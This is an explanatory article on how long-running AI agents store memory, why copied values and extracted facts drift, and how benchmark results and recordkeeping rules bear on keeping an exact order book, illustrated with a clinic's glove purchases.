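# Can AI agents keep exact records over long deployments?

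## How agents store what they know, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task. Some agents now run for weeks or months. They take orders, keep customer details and accounts, and log their own work, and people come to rely on these records. Whether the records stay exact depends a good deal on how the agent stores them, because in many designs a language model writes, shortens or rewrites the stored text.

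A language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a few digits) at a time, adding each to the text so far before producing the next. Every output depends on the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can read at one time (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026). In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) call standard models stateless because anything held only in the context window is lost when a session ends.

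The harness, the ordinary program around the model, makes up for that. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness controls what the model sees, which tools it may call, where state is stored and when the work stops. It can also save information in a memory store, which is anything outside the model that keeps information between sessions, such as a folder of text files, a database or a search index. When an agent "remembers" something, the harness has fetched some text and added it to the model's context window, and the model has generated new text from a context that includes it.

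For example, a clinic's purchasing agent records order 1187 for 40 boxes of gloves at €14.35 each, €574.00 in total. The clinic has a standing rule that orders above €500 need sign-off, and the order and the rule together would fit on an index card.

### Copying a value and producing it again

When a database stores a price of 14.35, it copies the characters and returns the same ones every time a program reads them. This is called deterministic storage because the same operation always gives the same result. A language model on its own has no such operation. To write 14.35 into a note, it has to generate the digits again, picking each token from a set of probabilities that depend on the text in its context window. If the price is in that text, the right digits are overwhelmingly likely but not certain, and nothing in the procedure compares the result with the original.

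Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* that if each token has a small chance ε of being wrong, the probability that a text of T tokens is entirely correct is roughly (1 − ε)^T. If ε were one in ten thousand, a value chosen only for illustration, a text of 1,000 tokens would be free of errors about 90% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about 37% of the time.

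They also tested copying directly by giving eleven open-weight models lists of decimals of about 28 digits each and asking for Python code containing every number. With 100 numbers, about 41% of 2,200 runs were perfect, and one model, gpt-oss-120b, made no mistakes. With 300 or 500 numbers, none of the 4,400 runs was perfect. The best run with 500 numbers contained 271 of them, and more than half of the 500-number runs contained none.

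Those models are old by now. Some runs may have hit a limit on output length, which Haque and colleagues could not rule out, and random 28-digit decimals are among the hardest things for a model to copy, since the surrounding words give no clue that a digit is wrong. A current model asked to copy "€14.35" once will almost certainly get it right. But an agent that runs for months may write the price into a note, then into a summary of the notes, then into a tidied version of the summary and an email to the supplier. The model generates the price anew each time, with a small chance of error. These errors are easy to miss because an order at €14.53 looks as plausible as one at €14.35. Haque and colleagues recommend using the model for planning and deterministic tools for exact output and checking.

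### Where the information sits

Two systems from 2023 shaped much of what came after. *Generative Agents* (2023) populated a simulated town with 25 characters and gave each one a "memory stream", a dated list of observations in plain language. The program retrieved the observations that scored highest for recency, importance and relevance. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) treated the context window like a computer's main memory and outside storage like its disk, and let the model move text between the two. The system later grew into the Letta platform (*Model-Native Computing Architecture*, 2026).

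The simplest way to store order 1187 is to keep it in the context window. The supplier's confirmation stays there, and the model can read the original words. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this approach fully transparent but "ruthlessly capacity-limited". Eventually the window fills up, and the harness has to replace the history with a shorter version. This is called compaction.

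Many products therefore keep notes in text files. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the Claude model works on a folder of files that outlasts the session. The model only requests an operation, such as viewing a file or replacing a line, and the developer's application carries it out. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts each session by loading instructions that people have written and notes that the model wrote in earlier sessions because they seemed likely to be useful later. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* warns that Claude treats both as context, not enforced configuration. If the clinic's €500 rule exists only as a line in a notes file, the model will probably follow it. To make the rule binding, the clinic needs code in the harness that checks the total and blocks any order that breaks the rule.

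A search index suits larger amounts of text. The harness cuts the text into fragments or short facts and has a model turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question comes in, the harness fetches the fragments whose embeddings are closest to the question's. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026) gives Mem0 and MemoryBank as examples. Such indexes can hold millions of records, but they search by similarity, so a search for glove order 1187 can return order 1178 instead.

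The remaining option is to store facts with an explicit structure. In a graph, order 1187 links to its supplier, its product and so on. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies Zep as a graph-based system that also dates its facts, so it can mark one as no longer valid and still keep it. A table stores facts in rows and columns, so software can answer "which orders last week were above €500?" by plain calculation. Some products already use an ordinary database for memory. Docker's *Memory Tool*, for example, keeps an agent's facts in SQLite, a small and very common database.

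A database such as SQLite returns whatever the model put into it, so if the model stored a wrong price, the record stays wrong. Whether code or a model wrote an entry matters at least as much as where it is stored, and *Agent Memory* (2026) sorts systems on this basis. Some leave the history in the prompt unchanged, and some use fixed code that only cuts and indexes the text. Others have a model extract facts or summaries at set moments, or let the model decide when to write and change records. Code that only cuts and indexes leaves the source text (the original words, document or tool output) intact. Once a model extracts or edits, the store holds the model's version, and the original is lost unless someone arranged to keep it.

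ChatGPT's memory is largely written by the model. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the announcement of its 2026 memory system, describes a background process that goes through past chats and keeps revising a synthesis of what matters about the user. OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, says that memory does not retain every detail from every conversation. On OpenAI's own test of factual recall, the system reached 82.8%, up from 67.9% a year earlier, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. That is a real improvement for a chat assistant, but it is far too low for an order book. OpenAI also leaves this version of memory off by default in its healthcare product and tells users there to keep protected health information out of it.

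### Four kinds of error

Fidelity is the degree to which a stored or recalled entry says what its source said, no more and no less. The entry for order 1187 can lose it in four ways:

- Omission: the note reads "1187, 40 boxes of gloves, ordered", and the price is missing.
- Distortion: "needs sign-off" turns into "signed off".
- Fabrication: the entry gives a delivery date that nobody ever mentioned.
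- Loss by overwriting: the clinic cuts the order to 30 boxes, the agent puts €430.50 where €574.00 stood, and no trace of the old total remains.

If the agent overwrites the old figure with the new one, which is below €500, anyone who opens the record later will conclude that the order never needed sign-off. The problem is easy to miss because the new figure is correct.

Researchers have seen each of these failures in real systems or can show how it could happen. In an example from *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a woman's plan to build an academy some day entered the memory as the statement that she "is actively building" it. One of the characters in *Generative Agents* knew that a neighbour was running for mayor, and when asked about it added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. Claude is told that the "create" command in Anthropic's memory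 tool "creates or overwrites" a file. The reference behaviour is to return an error if the file already exists, but the documentation also allows overwriting, so the clinic's developer decides whether an old order file can be lost this way. Anthropic's hosted service is safer. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, it saves every change as a version that nobody can alter, but it may delete older versions after 30 days, so a clinic that closes its books once a year would have to export them.

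Omission is by far the most common error. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) counted errors each time a system updated its memory. In the best system tested, 8.08% of updates left out something important, 0.14% corrupted a fact and 0.01% contained an invented one. A language model judged the errors, so the two small figures are rough. Omissions are more common because building a memory requires compression, which leaves things out even when everything the model writes is true.

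When a memory is distorted, it does about as much damage as a missing one. In another experiment, *Memory Is a Derivation* changed only the one memory that a model needed for its answer. Removing the memory raised the failure rate by 93 to 99.5 percentage points, depending on the model, and distorting it raised the rate by 84 to 93 points. For the clinic, distortion may well be worse, because a missing price can send someone back to the supplier's confirmation, while a reader who finds "signed off" has no reason to check anything.

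Good search cannot repair any of this afterwards. If the price was never stored, no query can retrieve it, and *Memory Tax* (2026) makes the same point about storage losses in general. Lam and colleagues add that an error in a fixed search index affects one lookup at a time, while an error in a memory that the agent keeps rewriting becomes part of the input to the next version.

### A useful memory and an exact record

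Much of the research on agent memory measures whether the memory helps the agent do its job, rather than whether it is exact. *Leto* (Chen and Paracha, 2026) argues that this is the right thing to measure. In its example, a user in a wheelchair asks an agent to book a hotel but doesn't mention the wheelchair. A memory system that looks for entries matching the request finds the user's hotel preferences, and the agent books a hotel that fits them but that the user can't use. Every stored fact was accurate, but the agent failed because it wasn't shown the one about the wheelchair.

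They define the utility of a memory M for a request x as

U(x, M) = y(x, M) − y(x, ∅)

where y is 1 if the agent succeeds at the task and 0 if it fails, and ∅ means no memory at all. A memory can therefore help (+1), make no difference (0) or do harm (−1). Their results contain a striking case of fidelity and utility coming apart. On the multi-domain part of PERMA, a benchmark of personalised tasks, Letta had the highest fidelity score of the seven memory systems compared, 2.28 on a scale from 1 to 4. An agent using it completed 54.8% of the tasks. The same agent with no memory completed 60.5%.

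A memory can also be useful without being exact. Suppose the clinic's agent remembers only that "the clinic buys about 40 boxes of gloves at a time, for a bit under €600". That is enough to prepare the next order, so its utility for that request is +1. But the bookkeeper can't use it to match order 1187 against an invoice for €574.00. An exact record has to serve people who were never part of the agent's task. An auditor may check any row in the book, including one that no request to the agent has used since it was written, so every row has to be right.

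Memory in a personal assistant works differently. OpenAI's published criteria for good memory are that it carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and stays current as time passes. OpenAI illustrates staying current with a planned July trip to Singapore, which the system rewrites as a past trip once the user is home. This suits restaurant recommendations, but in an order book the same kind of update would change "delivery due on 3 July" to "delivered on 3 July" because the date had passed. That would distort the record unless someone had seen the goods arrive.

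Chen and Paracha criticize the field for testing memory for fidelity to the past. Zhou and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint, that it tests for success at the end task and treats the memory system as a black box. Both descriptions fit popular benchmarks such as LoCoMo and LongMemEval, which grade a system's answers to questions about a long conversation. These benchmarks don't check every stored amount against its source, so an entry that no question touches can be wrong without lowering the score. Memory products are built with similar priorities. Of nine memory systems inventoried in *KV-LTM* (2026), only MemPalace is meant to retain everything verbatim.

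A single system can serve both purposes, and Leto partly does. It keeps every conversation, uses the extracted facts only as keys for finding the original messages, and marks outdated facts as superseded instead of deleting them. Chen and Paracha do this to keep the system useful, because discarding a detail spoils every later request that depends on it, and storing an unneeded one takes little space. The bookkeeper can also get the supplier's original wording from this system, provided that someone goes back and reads it.

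## Deciding which records must be exact

A clinic that wants an exact order book doesn't need everything its agent keeps to be exact. The agent will also have notes like "this supplier answers faster by phone", and nobody comes to harm if the wording of such a note shifts a little over a few months. Exactness takes design effort, so whoever builds the system should first decide which entries need it. Five classes cover most of what an agent keeps:

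- Exact values, such as the order number, the quantity or the price of €14.35. They tolerate no error at all, since €14.53 is simply a different price.
- Verbatim texts, such as the supplier's confirmation. Here the wording is the record. If the clinic and the supplier later argue about delivery terms, even an accurate paraphrase settles nothing.
- Standing rules, such as sign-off above €500. The phrasing can vary, but the threshold, the exceptions and the dates on which the rule applied can't. A wrong rule can do more damage than a wrong price, because the agent applies it to every later order.
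- Values computed from others, such as the total of €574.00 or the month's spending on gloves. The clinic can afford to lose one, because code can calculate it again. It can't afford a stored total that disagrees with the quantity and the price.
- Impressions and lessons, such as "deliveries tend to be late in August". These survive rewording, and a few can go missing. They become dangerous when one of them holds the only copy of a fact.

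One email can contain several of these. Suppose a supplier writes: "We confirm 40 boxes at €14.35. From October, orders above €1,000 need prepayment. Sorry for the slow reply, our warehouse is moving." The price is an exact value, the prepayment condition is a standing rule, the remark about the warehouse is worth an impression at most, and the whole email is a verbatim text. So the clinic has to sort by field rather than by document, and it should do this when it designs the database. If it leaves the sorting to the model each time, some prices will end up in the loose notes. In doubtful cases the stricter class is safer, because the agent can always summarize exact orders as "about 40 boxes at a time", but nobody can recover the orders from that summary.

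American securities law makes some of the same distinctions. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 17a-4, reproduced in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, specifies which records firms that trade securities must keep and for how long. These records include the originals of all business communications received, the quantities and prices of securities held, and trial balances with their working papers. Two of the rule's details apply well to an agent.

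A firm must keep each compliance manual, with every revision, until three years after it stops using the manual. The clinic also needs to keep old versions of its rules. If it raises the sign-off limit to €800 next spring and the agent overwrites the old rule, an auditor can no longer tell whether order 1187 needed a signature. A firm may regenerate its reports on unusual account activity on request instead of storing them, but if a recent software change has altered their format, it must attach an explanation of the change. Similarly, the clinic can rely on recomputing a total only if it knows which code computed it.

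### What established record keeping demands

Medicines regulators use a checklist called ALCOA+. The letters stand for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate, and the plus adds complete, consistent, enduring and available. According to RAPS's *PIC/S finalizes GMP data integrity guidance*, PIC/S, an international scheme for cooperation between medicines inspectors, expects all nine of both paper and electronic systems. A one-page guide from the University of South Alabama explains them in plain words, and each has a fairly direct meaning for an agent:

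| Criterion | In plain words | For the clinic's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | It is obvious who created or changed a record, when and why | The log names the model, the session and the person who gave the instruction |
| Legible | People can read it easily | The bookkeeper can read an entry without asking a model to interpret it |
| Contemporaneous | Staff record data as they observe it | The harness logs an order when the agent places it, not from a summary that evening |
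| Original | Originals, not photocopies | The store holds the supplier's email as it arrived |
| Accurate | Free of error | The price matches the email |
| Complete | An audit trail proves that nothing is missing | Shortening the agent's history deletes nothing from the order book |
| Consistent | Entries run in order of time, with time stamps | Code assigns the time stamps, and the model doesn't write them |
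| Enduring | The record stays readable for a long time | Orders outlast the session and any change of memory provider |
| Available | People can get at it whenever they need it | A search for 1187 returns 1187 |

"Original" is the hardest of these criteria for an agent to meet, because anything a model writes from a source is at best a copy. By this standard, the supplier's email is the record, and the agent's entry is a convenient way to find it. "Accurate" concerns truth, but most of the other criteria are there so that somebody can find out later what happened.

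Rule 17a-4 sets technical requirements for a "complete" record. Firms used to have to keep electronic records in a format that nobody can rewrite or erase. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* explains that they can still do so or use an audit trail instead. The compliance date for the change was 3 May 2023, according to the SEC's answers to common questions. With an audit trail, a firm may alter a record as long as the system preserves every modification and deletion, the date and time of each action, the identity of the individual responsible (where applicable), and any other information needed to re-create the original. Under those terms, the clinic's agent could replace €574.00 with €430.50, provided that the old total stayed recoverable. An agent isn't an "individual", so a clinic that borrows this standard should log both the model that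 made the change and the person it was working for.

The law firm WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) points out that the trail applies only to final records, not to drafts. A broker needs a trail for its daily list of trades but not for each update to that list during the day. The notes an agent makes while comparing glove suppliers are roughly equivalent to those updates, so they can stay messy. Order 1187 became a final record when it went to the supplier.

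The rule also requires a system to check automatically that its processes for storing and retaining records are complete and accurate. This check protects an entry only after it has been stored, so it does not correct a price that the model entered wrongly.

The EU's AI Act requires a different kind of record. High-risk AI systems must be able to log events automatically over their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the system operates, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. Providers and organisations that use these systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*. These duties don't apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed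 the 2 August 2026 start date for stand-alone high-risk systems. The date is now 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

Stand-alone high-risk systems include those for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that orders gloves most likely falls outside the logging duty, but one that also screened job applicants for the clinic probably wouldn't. Even where the duty applies, an event log can show that the agent edited order 1187 at 14:02 without showing whether the new total is right. Keeping logs for six months is also not long enough for anyone who closes the books once a year.

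The strictest of these texts, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, is a draft addition to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP) for medicines. It covers only models that don't learn during use and that give identical outputs for identical inputs. Generative AI and language models therefore "should not be used in critical GMP applications", meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In other applications, qualified staff must take responsibility for the suitability of the model's outputs. If a firm has tested a model less because a person makes the final decision, someone may have to review every output.

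Repeatability is a slightly odd criterion, because a model that turned €14.35 into €14.53 every time would meet it, and only testing would expose the error. The draft does require testing, and under one of its clauses a model's acceptance criteria should be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. That standard is useful even for a glove order. A clinic that wants to apply it has to count the mistakes in last year's order book, which a person kept, because otherwise it can't tell whether the agent is an improvement.

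Human reviewers can also miss errors that show up only when many records are compared. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a manufacturer he advised, whose AI tool graded the risk of production incidents. Staff approved each grade, and each looked reasonable. Comparing months of results then showed that one site's incidents were always graded medium or low, though some should have been graded high. The tool had learned from a plant that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, so the words the model associated with high risk never appeared.

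As of Bhandari's column of 4 November 2026, the annex was still a draft, about 1,300 comments had come in, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) expected a final text by the end of the year. The final text may drop the draft's exclusion of language models. For a workshop in the summer of 2026, EMA asked outside experts how reliably guardrails can prevent, detect or contain fabricated data, and whether some critical decisions should stay closed to these models even with safeguards (*Good manufacturing practice*). In an interview with Cell & Gene (2026), EMA's Brendan Cuddy said the feedback favoured rules based on risk and use over rules based on the type of technology. Such rules would fit with sorting records by class, because the same model could then write impressions freely but play no part in storing prices.

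### How small errors add up

None of these texts gives an acceptable number of wrong entries. The clinic has to set its own limit, and whether it can stay within that limit depends heavily on how often a model rewrites each record.

Suppose that a model alters a value with probability p each time it rewrites it. As with the tokens of a long text, the chances multiply, and the value survives n rewrites with probability

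(1 − p)^n

At p = 1%, about 37% of values survive 100 rewrites. At 0.1%, about 90% do.

Suppose the clinic has 5,000 order records, and an agent rewrites all of them once a month to tidy them. If each rewrite has a 0.1% chance of corrupting the record, about 60 records will be wrong after a year (5,000 × (1 − 0.999^12)). The 0.1% rate is only an illustration, but it is close to the rate for the best system in the *TRUSTMEM* tests, which corrupted a fact in 0.14% of its updates. The errors would also be hard to notice, since a spot check of 50 records would miss all of them more often than not.

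The expected number of wrong records after a year changes with both the error rate and the schedule:

| Rewrites per year | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 4 (quarterly) | 197 | 20 | 2 |
| 12 (monthly) | 568 | 60 | 6 |
| 52 (weekly) | 2,035 | 253 | 26 |
| 365 (daily) | 4,872 | 1,530 | 179 |

As long as few records are wrong, the number of wrong records is close to 5,000 × n × p, so halving n helps as much as halving p. A clinic that keeps rewriting its records monthly and waits for a model ten times as accurate goes from 60 wrong records to 6. If it keeps its present model but has it write each record only once, it goes from 60 to 5. The clinic can make that change today, while p depends largely on which models the AI companies release. If the supplier sends its confirmations as structured data and code copies the price into the database, n is zero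 for that price and the model's error rate doesn't affect it.

The same approximation also gives the error rate the clinic can tolerate. If it will accept one wrong order a year among 5,000, n × p must be at most 1 in 5,000. A model that writes each record once can then make one error per 5,000 writes, but a model that rewrites every record monthly can make only one per 60,000. To be 95% sure that no record is wrong after a year of monthly rewriting, the clinic would need a rate of about one in 1.2 million. The rate can be much higher for impressions. If 568 of 5,000 notes about suppliers' habits have changed by December, the clinic will probably never notice.

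The formula assumes that p stays constant, that errors are independent, and that no later rewrite happens to correct a wrong value. In practice, some values are harder to copy than others. Suppose one value in ten, such as a long product code, has a p of 1%, while the others never change. The average p is still 0.1%, but about 94% of values survive 100 rewrites instead of 90%, because the errors are concentrated in the same few values.

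Errors can also come in batches, for instance when a model shifts a column and gets hundreds of prices wrong at once. The average across many clinics might still be 60 errors, even if most clinics see none for years and one loses half its order book. Six clean months are therefore weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. Measured runs depart from the formula, which is more useful for comparing two designs than for predicting one clinic's year.

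The number of wrong orders also depends on whether p is the error rate per record or per value. The estimate of 60 is based on a rate of 0.1% per record, but each order contains six values (a number, a supplier, a date, a quantity, a price and a total). If the model has a 0.1% chance of altering each value at each monthly rewrite, about 350 orders contain an error after a year. Having code calculate the total reduces that to about 290.

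## Writing an entry

An agent has to write each record once, even if it rarely rewrites any. Code can copy structured data, but most of what reaches a clinic's agent is ordinary language. In most memory systems, a model turns that language into short entries, a step researchers call extraction.

The model reads source text, such as an email or the last 40 messages of a chat. It picks out what seems worth keeping and restates each item as a short sentence that makes sense on its own. In more careful designs, it also attaches a pointer to the message each item came from. The harness then saves the result.

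Picking what to record and restating it both lose information, sometimes on purpose. The extraction prompt printed in *PSD* (2026) sets a limit of five memories per conversation segment, with three or four preferred, and forbids copying text directly. That is reasonable for a chatbot that remembers its user's hobbies. But if a supplier confirms seven orders in one segment, an agent with this prompt has to drop two of them or combine several in one entry, and reword whatever it keeps.

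Restating a message makes the stored entry understandable on its own. "Same again, but 30 this time" is useless as an entry because a later reader can't tell what "same" was. The agent has to rewrite it as "the clinic orders 30 boxes of gloves", which takes interpretation and can go wrong. Recording the source of a fact is easier. *Memory-R2* (2026) prompts the model to tag every fact with the ID of the message it came from, so that later steps can trace the fact back.

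### How "may reorder" becomes "reorders"

In January the practice manager writes to the agent, "We're fine for now. I may reorder gloves in March if the flu season drags on." The agent stores "The clinic reorders gloves in March."

The entry records a possibility as a fact, omits the condition about the flu season, and uses the present tense, which suggests that the clinic does this every March. As a result, it makes the manager's thinking aloud look like purchasing policy. These errors are easy to miss at a glance because the product and the month are right.

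In March a new session loads the entry without the message. The agent has no reason to doubt the entry, so it orders 40 boxes. The order costs €574.00, which is above the €500 limit, so somebody has to approve it and may ask where it came from. An order for 30 boxes, at €430.50, would go straight to the supplier.

A safer entry gives the uncertain parts fields of their own:

- Item: gloves
- Action: reorder
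- Status: possible (the other choices are planned, ordered and received)
- When: March 2026
- Condition: the flu season runs long
- Source: the manager's message of 12 January 2026, with its exact words

The model now has to pick a status, though it can still pick the wrong one. A person who sees "planned" next to the manager's "may" can spot the mistake without opening the mailbox.

### How much extraction misses

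A benchmark that grades only final answers can't show whether a wrong answer comes from a missing entry, a missed update or a misreading of a correct entry. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) is a benchmark that tests extraction, updating and answering separately.

They generated conversations between an assistant and 20 invented users whose jobs, health and tastes change over the years, and marked 14,948 facts that a memory system ought to hold. After each session they compared the system's entries with the marked facts, using GPT-4o as the judge. Human annotators reviewed 700 of the sessions and found 95.7% of the material correct, so the answer key has some errors of its own. Four of the measures matter most here:

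- Extraction recall is the share of the facts due for storage that the system stored correctly.
- Correct updates are the share of changed facts for which the system recorded the right new version.
- False-memory resistance concerns traps, in which the assistant mentions something untrue and the user doesn't confirm it. It is the share of traps that the system kept out of its memory.
- Correct answers are the share of 3,467 questions that a model answered correctly from the memory.

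In one trap, the assistant recalls that the user's friends Linda and Mark had been supportive. The user then thanks Linda and Joseph, but the memory system stores Mark.

The first scores were poor. MemOS, the best system, stored 74.1% of the facts it should have and made 62.1% of the updates correctly. Mem0, a widely used product, managed 42.9% and 25.5%. At most 1.2% of any system's updates were wrong, but Chen and colleagues caution that this low figure isn't reassuring. Most of the failed updates were never made, because the system hadn't stored the original fact. The researchers then added unrelated text to each user's history to bring it to a million tokens. Mem0's recall fell to 3.2%, while that of MemOS rose to 81.9%. A system that stores many of the facts in a short trial can therefore miss almost all of them in a longer one.

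Those scores are no longer current. In April 2026, *MemReader* (Kang, Li and colleagues) reported 96.6% recall and 94.6% correct updates on the same conversations. The team trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, specifically to write memories. For each message, the model can save an entry, hold incomplete information until more arrives, search older memories to work out what a phrase like "same again" refers to, or ignore the message.

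Later systems have not reached that level. *TRUSTMEM*, from June 2026, stored 56.7% of the facts and made 46.8% of the updates correctly. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes MOSAIC, a July 2026 system that did better on recall and gave the most correct answers but still missed or mishandled over 40% of the updates.

| System | Reported | Extraction recall | Correct updates | False-memory resistance | Correct answers |
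|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memobase | Nov 2025 | 14.6% | 5.2% | 80.8% | 35.3% |
| Supermemory | Nov 2025 | 41.5% | 16.4% | 51.8% | 54.1% |
| Mem0 | Nov 2025 | 42.9% | 25.5% | 56.8% | 53.0% |
| Zep | Nov 2025 | – | 47.3% | – | 55.5% |
| MemOS | Nov 2025 | 74.1% | 62.1% | 44.9% | 67.2% |
| MemReader (4B) | Apr 2026 | 96.6% | 94.6% | 19.2% | 57.0% |
| MOSAIC | Jul 2026 | 83.9% | 55.8% | 69.7% | 73.1% |

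(Zep has no function for listing the entries from one session, so its extraction scores are missing.)

MemReader resisted only 19.2% of the traps, so it stored about four in five of the false statements. The table in Kang and colleagues marks a low figure here as good, but by the benchmark's definition it is bad. Memobase has the highest resistance, but it stores very little, and a system that stored nothing would score 100%.

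MemReader also gave fewer correct answers than MemOS, though its memory was far more complete. Kang and colleagues suggest that search and the answering model are responsible. The false entries may have contributed too. The results aren't fully comparable, because Kang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to answer and to judge, while the original tests used GPT-4o. MemTensor, which develops MemOS and has built MemReader into it, employs authors of both papers, so an independent replication would be welcome.

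Even 96.6% is too low for bookkeeping. An agent that missed 3.4% of 5,000 orders would leave about 170 unrecorded. The benchmark is also easier than a long deployment in one respect. As *Route to Remember* (2026) points out, each question comes in the first session in which the system could answer it, so the scores don't show whether an entry is still there months later.

### Keeping the words, the facts or both

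A builder can respond to these losses by skipping extraction. The harness then splits the source text into pieces, stores them word for word, and leaves interpretation until someone asks a question. Alternatively, it can store only extracted facts, or store both the text and the facts and link each fact to its source.

Most comparisons between these designs test whole products, so the search method and the answering model differ along with the stored text. In *Fidelity Before Structure*, Tao An (2026) changed only the stored text and kept the search, the answering model and the judge the same. One version of the memory held the conversation in verbatim chunks of 512 characters. For the other, GPT-4o mini turned each batch of 40 messages into typed entries such as decisions, key facts and events, each with a short supporting quotation.

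The verbatim chunks led to more correct answers than the extracted entries. On 699 questions from the LoCoMo benchmark, 43.9% of answers were correct with the chunks and 28.0% with the entries. On the 500 questions of LongMemEval-S, the figures were 67.4% and 45.4%. LoCoMo also has 841 questions about a single fact, much like "what did we pay for order 1187?". On these, the figures were 82.6% and 49.3%, a gap about twice as wide as on the other 699.

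An ran six controls to find out why extracted entries scored lower than chunks. Entries are shorter than chunks, so the answering model sees less text when it gets 15 of each, but raising the number of entries to 60 recovered only 1.2 points. It made little difference to remove the overlap between chunks, the graph of links between items or the keyword part of the search, or to extract once per session instead of once per 40 messages. The sixth control stored single sentences in their original wording, which were about as short as the extracted entries. It showed that the size of the pieces accounts for 6.6 points of the 16.3-point gap, and that most of the rest comes from losing the original wording.

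He also deleted words at random from the chunks. Accuracy fell from 43.9% to 35.5% with about four-fifths of the text left, and to 9.0% with one-fifth.

Of 58 questions answered correctly only with the chunks, 29% involved a fact that no entry contained. In another 40%, the fact survived only in a field of surrounding raw text, because the model had never made an entry of it. Rewording can also weaken an instruction. In one of An's examples, a programming assistant is told "Please use type hints everywhere", and a summary turns this into "the user prefers type hints". A clinic's sign-off rule could weaken into a preference in the same way.

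The experiment covers only one set of entry types and mostly models from the GPT-4o generation, although a repeat with Claude models gave a similar gap (53.9% to 33.2%). Verbatim storage did worse, however, on questions that had no answer in the conversation. With chunks, the system correctly declined to answer only 6.5% of these questions, against 15.0% with entries, because the search always turned up something that looked relevant.

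Extraction won one test, the one most like keeping an order book. An planted facts that each fitted exactly one type of entry and asked questions that combined several of them. The system with entries answered 81.0% of these questions correctly, and the one with chunks about 25%. He warns against reading much into this, since a simpler search over the same kind of chunks reached 55.5%. Still, the fields of a purchase order (number, supplier, quantity and price) are settled before the email arrives, so filling them in is a more promising job for a model than deciding what in a conversation will matter later.

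The best case for extracting facts from ordinary conversation is that it improves search. In *Rethinking How to Remember*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that the top five results contained the evidence for an answer more often when the search covered extracted facts than when it covered chunks of raw dialogue. Their explanation is that a search for "career" in raw dialogue brings up every sentence with "job" in it, whereas a fact condenses several messages into one clear statement. But the facts had also lost 14.5% more of the words in the correct answers than the dialogue had.

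The TriMem system searches stored facts and then follows a link from each one to the original messages. Removing the original messages lowered its average F1 score (a measure of word overlap between its answers and the correct ones) by 4.7 to 13.3 points, depending on the model.

Sun and colleagues also report a result that seems to contradict An's. With GPT-4.1 mini, a system called SimpleMem that stores only extracted facts scored 50.3, while plain search over chunks scored 25.6. These are whole systems with different search methods and prompts, so extraction may not be the cause of the difference. Both papers agree that the original should be kept. When An put chunks and entries in the same store, accuracy was 42.5%, not significantly different from chunks alone.

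MemPalace, the verbatim system mentioned earlier, shows how simple this can be. It became famous in April 2026 for scoring 96.6% on LongMemEval and for organising memories into the "wings" and "rooms" of an imaginary palace. *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) examined the code and found that the palace is a set of ordinary labels on database records. The score comes from storing text verbatim and searching it with the database's standard embedding model. MemPalace's own condensed format, once advertised as lossless, lowered the score to 84.2%.

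The 96.6% is the share of searches in which at least one of the first five results came from the right session. Answers were correct about 67% of the time. Dey and Viradecha report that a new version of Mem0, which extracts information rather than storing text verbatim, has reached 93.4% on the same benchmark, up from about 49%. They conclude that verbatim storage now has only a modest advantage. They may be right, but the 93.4% could be a score for answers rather than for search. MemPalace's maintainers withdrew their own comparison tables because they had mixed up the two kinds of score.

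Cost gives little reason to choose between verbatim chunks and entries. MemPalace makes no model calls when it writes, so writing incurs no fees and works offline. Verbatim text costs more later because the answering model has to read longer passages. In An's test with GPT-4o, chunks cost 65% more per question than entries, but they led to more correct answers, so a thousand correct answers cost $12.50 with chunks and $11.90 with entries. With the cheaper GPT-4o mini as the answering model, chunks cost less even per question.

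Privacy is the best argument against keeping everything. If someone at the clinic forwards an email chain with a patient's name at the bottom, a verbatim store keeps the name, while an extracted entry about gloves probably won't include it. However, to extract that entry, a model must first process the whole chain, often on another company's servers. MemPalace writes entries on the clinic's own machine, though a hosted model will still receive any passages later used for an answer.

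A clinic can limit the exposure by keeping originals in a separate store with stricter access and having the agent work mainly from the entries. *User as Code* (2026) describes a similar split. A model extracts facts into an append-only list, and the raw conversation is kept in a second index that the agent consults when someone wants a direct quotation.

### Does the source support the entry?

Storing both an entry and its source text helps only if people can get from the entry to the right passage. This link is the entry's provenance. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) found that many systems often keep a value but lose its source and the order in which updates arrived.

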